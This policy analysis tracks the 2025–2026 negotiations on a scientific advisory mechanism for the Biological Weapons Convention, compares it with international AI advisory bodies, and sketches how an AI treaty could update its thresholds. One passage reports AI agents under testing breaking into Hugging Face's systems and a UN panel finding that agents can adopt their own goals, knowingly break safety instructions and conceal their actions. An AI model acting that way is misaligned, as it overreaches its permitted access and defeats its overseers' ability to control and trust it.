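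Appointing the first committee would also be awkward. The draft requires members to come from the Review Group, but the Review Conference that creates the mechanism is supposed to appoint them. As CBW Events pointed out, the Review Group would have to exist before that conference, and so would a chair to compile the list of candidates. A one-off arrangement for the first appointments could solve this.

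Governments would have 60 days to nominate Review Group members, and the list would have to be ready 45 days before the group met. These two periods add up to 105 days, but the group is supposed to meet within 90 days of the annual meeting or Review Conference. This would mainly be a problem in the first year, when every seat is empty.

### Secrecy, conflicts of interest and cost

Both bodies would meet in closed session. A government with no expert in the Review Group could send an observer if it gave seven days' notice, and could submit its own expert's views in writing. Other observers would need the chair's written permission.

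The October draft's conflict-of-interest rules closely follow those of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, except that members would disclose a conflict to an elected chair instead of the Director-General. Governments and fellow members could also report a conflict. If the leaders failed to settle a case, it could go to the Meeting of States Parties or the Review Conference.

The BWC's regular budget, to which all States Parties contribute, would pay for ten days of meetings a year, committee members' participation, and three new full-time posts in the four-person Implementation Support Unit. The draft also provides for interpretation in six languages. Based on the staff and interpretation costs estimated for the earlier designs, the posts and meetings would cost roughly $1 million a year, excluding travel. That is about half of what the BWC's meetings and secretariat cost in 2023. The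 number of posts could still change, because in February 2026 states agreed on a paragraph about expanding the unit but left the staff numbers blank.

### What states changed in 2026

In February, states confirmed the committee's limit of 25 members. They also agreed that a new temporary group would need 60 days' notice before meeting, unless its members agreed to meet sooner. An earlier proposal had allowed an "emergency meeting", which would have led to disputes about what counts as an emergency.

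The changes in August were larger. In the most important one, which CBW Events reported, the Reporting Committee would now report "through the Review Group". The Review Group would report to States Parties every year, and each Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation.

Several other parts of the text also moved:

- The Review Group would discuss topics that the Review Conference assigned, plus any others that States Parties approved. This was the wording that Meyer read out on 18 August, according to the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript. States settled the paragraph three days later.
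- The Review Group would choose the chair and vice-chairs from among its own members each year. In the October draft, the annual meeting or Review Conference chose them. States had agreed on most of this paragraph by the end of the session.
- The Review Conference would choose up to ten replacement candidates for the committee. If a member left, States Parties would meet informally, possibly online, to pick a replacement. The October draft gave this job to the president of the Review Conference.
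- Formal meetings would take place in person in Geneva, but the committee could also meet informally online as often as it needed.
- Temporary groups could exist "for a specific time".

It was still unclear whether replacements had to come from the Review Group. In a United Nations transcript from 21 August, one delegation assumed they would, while another thought they could be people who had never served on it.

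States did not settle the rule on conflicts of interest. The August text would have required members of the committee and temporary groups to submit a statement to the Implementation Support Unit about any activity that could affect their impartiality. Meyer repeatedly asked what would happen if an expert lied, and whether the blame would fall on the expert or the government that nominated them. Delegates suggested requiring the statement before appointment, updating it throughout the term, reviewing the membership of anyone who gave false information, or making the statement voluntary. A Canadian delegate with a scientific background pointed out that such declarations are routine in science and not meant as a punishment. That is a good argument for keeping the rule even without a penalty, since governments can weigh advice better if they know who employs the adviser.

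The Implementation Support Unit circulated the resulting text, BWC/WG/9/CRP.1/Rev.7, on 27 August. By then, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the entire draft report. No part is final until states adopt the whole report. Meyer said on 20 August that he had "no doubt" that delegations would reopen agreed text in December, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). The Working Group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026.

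### An unexpected advance in April 2029

The following example uses the October 2025 text, which has the most complete calendar. It assumes that states adopt the mechanism in 2027, that it is running normally by 2029, that the annual meeting stays in mid-December, and that nobody objects at any stage. The exact days are illustrative. In April 2029, a laboratory publishes a method that makes a dangerous toxin much easier to produce. The subject falls within one of the Review Conference's broad themes but not within a topic already assigned.

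| Date | Step | Time since the advance |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 March 2029 | Review Group holds its yearly meeting | |
| 10 April 2029 | Laboratory publishes the method | |
| 12–14 December 2029 | Meeting of States Parties assigns the topic | 8 months |
| 4–7 March 2030 | Review Group makes its general assessment | 11 months |
| 13–15 May 2030 | Reporting Committee meets for the first time that year | 13 months |
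| 9–11 September 2030 | Reporting Committee adopts its report | 17 months |
| 11–13 December 2030 | Meeting of States Parties receives the report | 20 months |

The experts would meet for only ten days of those 20 months. Most of the rest would be spent waiting, including eight months before anyone formally asked them to look at the method.

If toxin production happened to be an assigned topic already, the process could be shorter. The committee could take up the new method at its May 2029 meeting and report in December, eight months after the advance. The draft also allows the Implementation Support Unit to post findings online, so even on the slow schedule, governments might be able to read the report in September 2030 rather than December.

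The August 2026 changes could make the process slower. If the committee has to report through the Review Group, and the Review Group still meets first each year, a committee report finished in September 2030 would have to wait until the Review Group met in March 2031, 23 months after the advance. If States Parties did not take it up until their own meeting in December 2031, 32 months would have passed. A German delegate warned on 18 August, in a discussion of reports to the Review Conference, that the order of meetings might make it impossible for the Review Group to consider the committee's report in time. States could avoid the problem by moving the Review Group's meeting to the autumn or letting its members clear the report in writing.

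The August wording also makes it less certain that the December meeting could assign the topic. That wording requires approval by "States Parties", and governments disagree about how much the annual meeting may decide. If only a Review Conference could approve new topics, the experts would have to wait until 2032 to begin.

### What a temporary group could save

A temporary working group could avoid most of the waiting. Suppose the Reporting Committee recommends one at its meeting in mid-May 2029, and each silence procedure lasts 30 days (the October draft doesn't set a length). Governments would approve the group by mid-June. If its chair then took two weeks to find suitable members, governments would approve them by the end of July. After the 60 days' notice that states agreed in February 2026, the group would first meet at the end of September, with about 11 weeks to finish its report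 for the annual meeting in mid-December.

The advice would then arrive eight months after the advance instead of 20. If the members waived most of the notice period, they would have more than four months to work, which seems much more realistic for a difficult scientific question.

This is close to the best case. It depends on the committee meeting a month after the advance and on money being available, since the group would rely on voluntary contributions or an extra decision to use the regular budget. If the same discovery came in October, after the committee's last meeting of the year, a temporary group could hardly report before the following December.

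The silence procedure is also uncertain. In February states disagreed over whether to use it at all or to leave the creation of temporary groups to the annual meeting or even the Review Conference. If one government broke the silence in June 2029, the proposal would have to wait until the December meeting at the earliest. A group that began work then would probably report in December 2030, at the same time as the ordinary process, so the procedure would save no time.

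### Where a single objection is enough

The example assumes that nobody objects, but the draft gives governments and experts many opportunities to object. The table lists these opportunities and the version of the text each depends on.

| Step | Who could object | Likely effect | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing broad themes | One state at the Review Conference | No theme, or a vaguer one, for about five years | October 2025 |
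| Assigning a topic | One state at the annual meeting | A year's delay or a narrower question | October 2025 |
| Appointing the Reporting Committee | One state at the Review Conference | The conference drops a candidate or appoints nobody | Both |
| Filling a vacancy on the committee | One state at an informal meeting | The seat stays empty | August 2026 |
| Creating a temporary group | One state, in writing | The subject returns to the yearly cycle | October 2025 |
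| Approving the temporary group's members | One state, in writing | The chair replaces an expert, or the group can't start | October 2025 |
| Adopting a body's agenda | One expert | The body doesn't discuss the item | October 2025 |
| Adopting the Review Group's assessment | One of up to 189 experts | Weaker wording or no assessment | October 2025 |
| Adopting the committee's report | One of up to 25 experts | Weaker wording or no report | October 2025 |
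| Adopting a temporary group's report | One of up to 15 experts | Weaker wording or no report | October 2025 |
| Passing the committee's report to states | One of up to 189 experts, if the Review Group must approve it | Delay or rewriting | August 2026 |
| Renewing the mechanism | One state at the Review Conference | The mechanism ends | Both |

In theory, the Review Conference could vote as a last resort to overcome an objection, but writing "by consensus" into the mechanism's terms would probably rule that out. On 21 August states agreed on two paragraphs without those words, according to a United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, but left the words in brackets elsewhere.

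Under the October draft, each body's report is supposed to include "different and any minority views", so an expert who thinks the new toxin method is harmless can record that opinion without stopping the others from giving theirs. But the body still has to adopt the report by consensus, so an expert who doesn't want governments to read the majority's view could block the report even if it fairly records their own. The draft has no fallback for this, such as a vote or a rule that the chair forwards the unadopted text with the objections attached.

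A more common result would probably be a weaker report. With a deadline approaching, 24 scientists might replace "this method substantially lowers the barrier to production" with "some experts considered that this method may lower the barrier" to get the 25th to agree. Governments would receive the report on time but might never learn that almost all the scientists had preferred the clearer wording.

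Although the experts would serve as individuals, governments would nominate them. A government that didn't want to be seen blocking a topic in December could hope that its expert would object in private in March. The August text would give that expert another chance to object if the Review Group had to approve the committee's report. Requiring approval from the Review Group, the larger and more political of the two bodies, would partly defeat the purpose of leaving the advice to a small committee.

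Some steps would be harder to obstruct. No government could veto another's nominee to the Review Group. Under the October draft, the outgoing chair would stay in office until states appointed a successor, so a dispute over the post would not leave the mechanism without a leader. The chair's annual summary would include the reports of all the bodies, so the committee could not suppress the findings of a temporary group.

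A deadlock over the committee's membership would do more harm, because if a Review Conference failed to appoint anyone, the committee might be empty for five years. In February, some delegates proposed that the next annual meeting appoint the members in that case. The 2017 annual meeting set a precedent by agreeing on the work programme that the 2016 conference had left open.

Renewal is the most serious of these weak points because it puts the whole mechanism at risk. The Implementation Support Unit has survived on the same terms since 2006, so a renewal clause need not end the mechanism. But a scientific body, unlike a secretariat, may well have published findings that some government disliked by the time its renewal is due. In February some states suggested that the mechanism continue until a Review Conference decided to end it, so that a single objection to ending it would be enough to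 keep it. The wording that states discussed on the morning of 18 August, according to a United Nations transcript, instead has each Review Conference "decide on the renewal of its mandate".

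## Why states have not yet agreed on the mechanism

Few BWC members object to a scientific advisory mechanism, and by August 2026 the members had provisionally agreed on most of its design. But the mechanism is part of a much larger package, and any government can hold up the whole package over a part it dislikes.

### The plan that failed in December 2024

The 2022 Review Conference gave the BWC Working Group seven topics: peaceful cooperation, science, confidence-building, verification, national laws, help for countries under attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances. It also asked for recommendations on two new mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for cooperation. The group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), diplomats had removed more and more detail from the science paragraph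 in the conference's last week to preserve consensus. The group's mandate therefore called for a scientific advice mechanism without specifying how it would work.

The group settled its procedures in March 2023 and then worked through the topics in turn. It made progress on science, as most delegations that expressed a preference came to accept the hybrid of a large open body and a small committee. By late 2024, many governments wanted a Special Conference in 2025 to adopt both mechanisms early. The chair, Frederico Meyer, circulated a draft decision for the conference on 8 December 2024.

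Russia stopped the plan on the second-to-last evening of that month's session by announcing that it read the group's mandate differently. By past practice, a Special Conference could achieve nothing without consensus. The session ended without even an attempt to adopt the routine report that lists meetings and documents. Thirty-nine states, mostly European but including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set out their own reading of the mandate in a joint paper, but this did not revive the plan.

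Guthrie, of CBW Events, thought Russia was using procedural objections to prevent discussion of substance. He saw Iran's objections as more substantive. Iran insisted that the group treat all parts of its mandate equally, which made it harder to adopt the science mechanism ahead of the rest.

### From half the text to 93.5%

When the group met again in December 2025, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned that failure to agree would probably delay any new measures until at least 2028. Delegates went through the chair's 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph and had reached page 21 when time ran out. They had agreed on about half of the draft, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). Guthrie complained that Iran kept reopening points on which no other delegation had supported it.

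One of Iran's arguments that week was that any biological advance with a significant chemical side belonged to the CWC instead. This would have narrowed the BWC's review of science considerably. Guthrie replied that if the CWC's members reasoned the same way, such advances would fall outside both treaties. Advances involving peptides and bioregulators would be obvious examples.

The group took a week from its August 2026 schedule to hold an extra session in February, and the agreed share of the text rose from about 60% to 75%. Guthrie noticed that the turnover of diplomats was also slowing the negotiations. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations had put great effort into teaching delegates how scientific advice works, but only a few of those delegates were still taking part, according to CBW Events.

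On the first day of the August session, delegations that had accepted paragraphs in informal talks refused to confirm them in public. Meyer ended the day early, telling everyone to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious. He kept the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting, and economic sanctions out of the main debate. From the third day, small groups negotiated several topics in parallel. This produced results, although delegations with only one person available could not follow them all.

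Delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the report's text by the end of the session, but the report is further from completion than that figure suggests. The figure does not account for some passages being harder to agree on than others, and delegates approved some paragraphs only by setting the disputed words aside. For example, Meyer reports that they accepted the paragraph on renewing the science mechanism except for the words "by consensus".

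The tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December, according to UNODA. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a video message that AI was increasing the danger of biological weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he said the treaty lacks a permanent body to assess science, a mechanism for cooperation and a way to verify compliance. The group had published no result by 7 December, so the positions below are those governments had taken by the end of August.

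### Annual or five-yearly reports

Under the draft of 18 August, the Reporting Committee, the small expert body, would write a report every year. A phrase in square brackets added that the report was "for consideration by the Review Conference". Meyer asked whether he could remove the brackets, and nobody objected. Several delegations then realised that they had approved the phrase, when they had expected it to be deleted or left undecided.

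Britain said a body meant to advise on emerging science would lose much of its value if it "saves up five annual reports" for one conference, according to a United Nations transcript. Panama pointed out that nobody had proposed waiting five years before approving cooperation projects. Germany and Singapore also wanted yearly reports, and the United States suggested sending them to the annual Meeting of States Parties.

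Russia replied that Article XII of the BWC assigns the review of science to the Review Conference. Cuba would not accept a reference to the annual meeting either. Iran wanted the committee to submit its findings to the Review Group, the larger expert body, which would then advise the Review Conference.

Russia's reading of Article XII is not very convincing. The article doesn't forbid other meetings to review science, and BWC members have discussed science between conferences for years. The underlying dispute is about who has the power to take decisions for the treaty. Some governments hold that only a Review Conference does, while others think the conference can delegate that power. In August 2025 someone asked why the same states could be trusted to decide correctly only at a Review Conference, once every five years.

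On 19 August a small group led by Pakistan settled on yearly reports to "States Parties". This wording does not name the annual meeting, so it leaves open where governments would discuss the reports. Russia objected to how observers may take part in the annual meeting, so the 2023 and 2024 meetings could not adopt their rules of procedure and dealt only with formalities. A scientific report sent to such a meeting could go undiscussed.

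### Consensus as protection and as a veto

Those who want the words "by consensus" throughout the text argue that multilateral cooperation depends on consensus. Their opponents say that a rule meant to encourage compromise has become a veto. Guthrie noted that the few delegations pressing hardest for the wording included those that had recently blocked agreement. Some delegates also objected that the Working Group should not tell a future Review Conference how to make decisions.

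Russia and Iran have reason to worry about majority decisions, because both were among the ten states outvoted at the OPCW in 2021 over sedating sprays. A government that expects to be in the minority will want a veto over any body whose findings might be used against it.

That argument is weaker for reports by scientists. Guthrie explained that academics can use "consensus" to mean broad agreement, whereas diplomats use it to mean that nobody actively objects. In February, many of the delegations that wanted consensus reports accepted that these could set out conflicting views, although one expert could still block a report's adoption.

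The consensus rule has hurt different countries at different times. In 2001 the United States rejected the verification protocol, and the talks had to stop because they required consensus, although a number of delegations wanted to continue. Guthrie wondered how many of the diplomats now defending consensus knew what their predecessors had said about it then.

### Who the experts would be

The draft asked for a fair geographical spread of experts and for gender balance. Niger wanted firmer wording, so that the committee would reflect "equitable geographical representation" rather than just give it due consideration. Algeria, South Africa, Panama, Thailand and others agreed. Russia and Iran supported geographical balance but preferred to refer to equal opportunities for men and women instead of "gender balance".

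The United States opposed all of this wording. When Meyer asked if it could join the others, its delegate answered "regrettably, we cannot" and gave no reason. One possible argument for its position is that the committee should choose members purely for their expertise, especially with only 25 seats. Supporters of the wording also had practical reasons. Panama's delegate said on 21 August that Latin America, Africa and Europe have different vulnerabilities, according to a United Nations transcript. Uganda, which has frequent disease outbreaks, did not want experts discussing its problems without anyone from the region. Spain added that it had already made a concession by accepting "gender balance".

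Governments that want regional balance on the committee must also agree on the regions. The BWC still uses three groups dating from the Cold War (Western, Eastern European and non-aligned), and Russia has declared itself a "Group of One". The most common suggestion for the committee was to use the UN's five regional groups.

States disagree about who should vouch that an expert has no conflicts of interest. Russia said that the nominating government does this, and that its word is guarantee enough. It feared that somebody could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work, and noted that it has no national practice of declaring conflicts of interest. Cuba said that the BWC had no way to check such declarations. India, which mentioned concerns about politicisation under the CWC, proposed voluntary statements made in good faith.

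France replied that without independent experts, the committee would only repeat the national positions that diplomats already exchange. Panama thought a voluntary rule could undermine the mechanism. Poland's delegate answered the fear of abuse most directly, saying that the OPCW's board has a stricter rule, which the delegate had never seen a government use to attack a member's impartiality. The United States argued that people with relevant experience often have some conflict of interest, and that governments need to know about it to judge the advice.

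### The ties to trade, sanctions and inspections

Article X of the BWC gives members a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology. Many developing countries see this right as what they get in return for joining the treaty, and the 2022 consensus depended on the promise of a cooperation mechanism. Since then, according to CBW Events, neither that mechanism nor the one for science and technology review has been likely to pass without the other. Delegates have even reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions follow the same order.

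Disputes about the cooperation fund can therefore delay scientific advice. In August the United States opposed letting the fund accept money from donors that are not States Parties, such as the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke on the point disagreed. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute if the EU could not. India recalled that the fund was originally meant to be paid for by compulsory contributions from all members, and that making contributions voluntary had already been a compromise.

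States find it even harder to agree on sanctions and export controls. Some governments argue that imposing economic sanctions and refusing export licences violate Article X. Exporting countries reply that the same equipment can be used in a vaccine plant or a weapons programme, and that each government must be free to refuse a sale. India and Norway led talks between the two sides, with the United States, France, Australia, Italy and Germany on one side and Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China on the other. In its proposals, India avoided the contested term "unilateral coercive measures", referred more vaguely to restrictions and limitations on transfers, and borrowed phrases from earlier Review Conferences and the CWC.

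This approach partly worked. On 21 August delegates approved a paragraph on such restrictions, although part of it remained open. They then could not agree on whether the cooperation mechanism's larger body "may", "should" or "will" write a factual report. Iran wanted "will", while the United States and Germany wanted "may" because a firmer word would strengthen the duty to report.

Verification is more naturally tied to science, since inspectors would need technical advice on what to look for. The draft would create a separate group, open to all members, to discuss verification for about 20 days a year. The treaty's secretariat estimated that the group would cost around $600,000 a year, or about 30% of the BWC's budget. In February the United States proposed limiting the talks to Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Others wanted them to cover "all provisions",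 which would include checking whether countries share technology under Article X. Governments also disagree on whether every measure must be legally binding. By the end of August, a compromise based on the wording of Article I had settled most of the list of subjects for the talks.

Linking these issues helps because it gives governments that care little about scientific advice a reason to accept it. A country that mainly wants laboratory equipment can support the science committee in return for the cooperation fund, and one that regards advice without verification as pointless at least gets talks on verification. But the link also means that a dispute over export licences can hold up the science committee, and that governments can withhold agreement on text they accept to win concessions elsewhere. On 18 August Russia refused to confirm several paragraphs on the science mechanism until others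 confirmed a paragraph in a different annex, apparently the one on verification measures. Russia defended this by saying that other delegations were also withholding text they had informally agreed to.

Separating scientific advice from the rest of the package would not necessarily bring agreement. The 2024 plan tried a milder version of this, taking the two mechanisms out of the package and leaving verification for later, and it failed. Under a consensus rule, a narrower deal gives states less to dispute but also offers less to those who need persuading.

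In February Guthrie wrote that "just a few delegations" were holding up progress, and in August he named Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. A week before the August session, Iranian and Russian ministers had agreed to cooperate more closely in forums including the BWC. Guthrie's account is broadly fair, but the United States was alone in its position on regional and gender balance and on outside donors. It also opposed a paragraph endorsing the Tianjin Guidelines for scientists, which it had championed in 2022.

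### If the package fails

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, remained optimistic but warned the group on 21 August, his last working day in Geneva, that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". States would not repeat the exercise, so they would be back where they were in 2021, before they had agreed to negotiate.

Guthrie also found it hard to see what the 2027 Review Conference could achieve after a failure, since many governments would be unwilling to spend another four years on talks that might lead nowhere. Even successful talks could be followed by delay. Meyer told delegates that they might need to find ways for the 2027 conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, because otherwise it might only start a process that had to wait for the next conference in 2032.

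According to CBW Events, some individual delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would be better. Guthrie considered the Geneva Protocol of 1925 the obvious choice. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so it could cover investigations of alleged attacks and the scientific advice that investigators need. Nobody could demand a matching cooperation mechanism, because the Protocol has no equivalent of Article X.

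The Protocol would serve most of the BWC mechanism's purposes poorly. Because it covers only use, advice under it would focus on how to recognise an attack more than on what a laboratory might soon be able to develop. It also has no secretariat or regular conferences, so states would have to create a body to receive the advice. Developing countries that value Article X would have little reason to help.

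Attaching scientific advice to the UN Secretary-General's existing mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons would not avoid the current disputes. In August 2025, some delegations wanted to protect that mechanism from any changes until the BWC had a working verification system. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries called on Guterres to review it, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). Scientific advice for such investigations could provoke a more direct political fight than advice on laboratory methods, because its conclusions might help to accuse a particular government of an attack.

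## What an agreement on AI could take from these bodies

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) in August 2025, while BWC members were still arguing about a scientific mechanism of their own. The panel published a report the following July. Another group has published the International AI Safety Report since January 2025. Governments therefore already have international scientific advice on AI, but no AI treaty that the advice could help keep up to date. The weapons conventions have more to offer on using advice to keep a treaty up to date than on setting up a source of advice.

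### Who has proposed copying them

Proposals for international AI bodies often mention the OPCW, but mostly for its inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI from the OPCW, the BWC and other cases. One lesson is that the BWC's lack of verification has undermined it, so an AI agreement will probably need strong verification from the start. Another is that such bodies often give extra power to technically advanced countries while seeking a geographical balance. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, reserves some board seats for countries with advanced nuclear programmes.

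Proposals for scientific advice on AI have tended to draw on models from outside the weapons conventions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a Commission on Frontier AI, which could be modelled on the UN's climate panel, its biodiversity panel, or the panel that studies ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. The ozone panel is the closest of these to the weapons bodies, because the Montreal Protocol also controls listed chemicals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites recommendations to involve policymakers in an AI panel, as the climate panel does.

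Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland. Ahmet Üzümcü headed the OPCW from 2010 to 2018, and its board advised him on Novichoks during that time.

The closest match to the OPCW's board is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its Article XIII would let a technical body require tests of AI models that developers had declared. The results would show whether the treaty's thresholds, some of them based on the amount of computing used in training, needed revision. The draft gives the example of a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better. The OPCW's board also advises on whether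 the schedules are out of date, but it can't require tests.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan to copy either the OPCW's board or the proposed BWC mechanism for AI.

### The UN panel on AI

The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General held an open call for candidates and proposed a list, which the Assembly approved. Governments could nominate candidates, but no more than two members could share a nationality or employer. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep those disclosures up to date.

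More than 2,600 people were candidates for the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. All 40 members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The whole membership could therefore change on one day. The BWC draft avoids this problem by giving some of the first members shorter terms.

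The panel must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year. The report goes to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and others. The panel can also publish short thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. Its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the Assembly held a meeting for this on 19 June 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

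The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. In the report, the panel (2026) warned that AI abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait for it. The next annual report is due for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

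The panel published again before then. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Less than 12 weeks later, on 21 September, the panel released a brief on the incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarizes the brief. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel separated these findings from its discussion of what might happen later, and it did not predict a severe loss of control.

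No government or UN official had to approve the brief. Members apparently didn't have to agree with every line either, since the July report represents a "broad consensus" and, according to its disclaimer, no member need endorse every point. By contrast, a single expert could block a report under the October 2025 draft for the BWC.

The panel has weaknesses too. Its founding resolution relies on existing UN resources and donations, so Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund paid for much of its early support. The General Assembly can also reconsider the panel's mandate at the session that begins in September 2027. However, the Assembly can decide by vote, so one government couldn't end the panel by objecting.

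### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for this report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN panel, leads it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the second edition in February 2026.

More than 30 people wrote that edition. A separate panel of advisers, nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave "technical feedback only" on the draft, and the writers had full discretion over the text. The report lists China among the nominating governments, but not the United States. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also reviewed the report, which makes no policy recommendations.

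Shorter Key Updates soon supplemented the annual International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was too slow. The first update appeared on 15 October 2025 (Australian Department of Industry, *First key update*, 2025), and the second followed in November (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025).

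### How the four bodies compare

The column for the BWC uses the October 2025 draft.

| | OPCW's board | Proposed BWC mechanism | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25 | Up to 189 in one group and 25 in another | 40 | Over 30 writers, plus advisers |
| Role of governments in choosing them | Nominate candidates | Nominate everyone and appoint the smaller group | May nominate, and approve the full list | Nominate the advisers |
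| Regular reports | Every year, with a larger one for each Review Conference | Every year, with a larger one for each Review Conference | Every year | Roughly every year |
| Faster work | Advice between meetings, working groups | Working groups | Thematic briefs | Key Updates |
| Can one expert block a report? | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| Recommends action? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Must governments reply? | No | No | No | No |

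The AI bodies have published quickly. They are freer than the weapons bodies, partly because so little depends on their findings. A government that dislikes a brief from the UN panel can ignore it, whereas advice from the OPCW's board may support a change to a binding list.

The General Assembly limited the UN panel's mandate to non-military AI, a gap that would matter a great deal for a treaty. The panel takes this limit to exclude even the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where that concerns the military. The BWC and CWC mainly restrain armies, so their advisers can hardly avoid military questions. An AI agreement that covered defence ministries would need either a new scientific body or a wider mandate for the UN panel.

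### Calls for a treaty

No binding treaty yet limits the development of advanced AI. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no technical thresholds.

Several people called for further action on AI in September 2026, around the UN's annual gathering of leaders. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. In his view, it was too late to ask for a pause, but institutions to set safeguards and standards would help (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention usually sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, so it might suit a fast-moving subject. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) called on governments to ban superintelligence,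 meaning AI far more capable than people, without waiting for "another warning shot". The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed leaders' calls for coordination but wanted practical measures (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

Military AI has its own diplomatic track. At a New York forum co-sponsored by six governments, ministers and UN officials called for talks to begin that November on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

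The United States is a large obstacle to any agreement that gives an international body real power. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel, a US official said the US "will not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. According to the UN panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13, so a treaty without the United States would leave out more than half of them.

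### A ban with a technical annex

If the United States, China and most other countries overcame these doubts, they could copy the basic structure of the CWC, which has a broad ban and separate lists that guide inspection.

The ban might forbid each member to develop or operate two kinds of AI system, or to let anyone on its territory do so:

- a system intended for killing large numbers of people
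- a system that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop"

The first depends on purpose, like the general purpose criterion. The second depends on effect, so it would apply even if the developer meant no harm. Its wording comes from the definition of loss of control in the UN panel's September brief.

The annex would specify which systems developers must declare and let inspectors test. It might, for example, cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As with the CWC's schedules, nobody would have a routine duty to report a system below the threshold, but a dangerous one would still be illegal.

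Now suppose that in March 2031 researchers publish a way to make many copies of a small model work together. With this method, systems trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations can take over company networks without human help, which previously required 10²⁶. The ban doesn't need to change, because anyone who runs such a system without being able to stop it is already in breach. But the annex no longer covers all the systems with this ability, and its threshold would have to fall by the same factor, from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁵, to include them.

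A lower threshold would also catch many harmless systems. If 20 developers had to make declarations before the change, perhaps 100 would have to afterwards. Under the CWC, governments accepted the Novichok entries, which put almost no burden on industry, but resisted a general rule on salts. Changing an AI threshold would usually be more like the rule on salts.

### What a scientific finding could set off

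Scientific advice does not automatically lead to new restrictions under either weapons convention. Under the CWC, only a government can propose a change to the schedules. The BWC draft comes closer, because a temporary working group recommended by the expert committee would go ahead unless a government objected, but the group would only produce more advice.

An AI agreement could instead attach a consequence to each type of finding:

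| The experts find that | What follows | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A new method matters to the agreement | They publish a report, and governments must reply within 60 days | Nobody |
| The annex misses dangerous systems | Governments hold a special meeting within 14 days | Nobody, though the meeting may decide to do nothing |
| Waiting for governments to decide could lead to serious harm | A lower threshold applies for 90 days | A majority of the governing council |

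Here is how the 2031 method might go through this system. The numbers are again only illustrative.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers publish the method |
| 7 | The technical body orders tests on several models, including some below the threshold |
| 21 | A panel of 20 experts finds, by 17 to 3, that the annex misses dangerous systems and that waiting is risky. The three dissenters publish their reasons |
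| 28 | The lower threshold takes effect provisionally |
| 35 | Governments hold their special meeting |
| 118 | The old threshold returns unless two thirds of the council have voted to keep the new one |

Developers would have new duties four weeks after the discovery. The process in the BWC draft could take 20 months just to deliver advice, and changing the CWC's schedules takes about a year even if no government objects.

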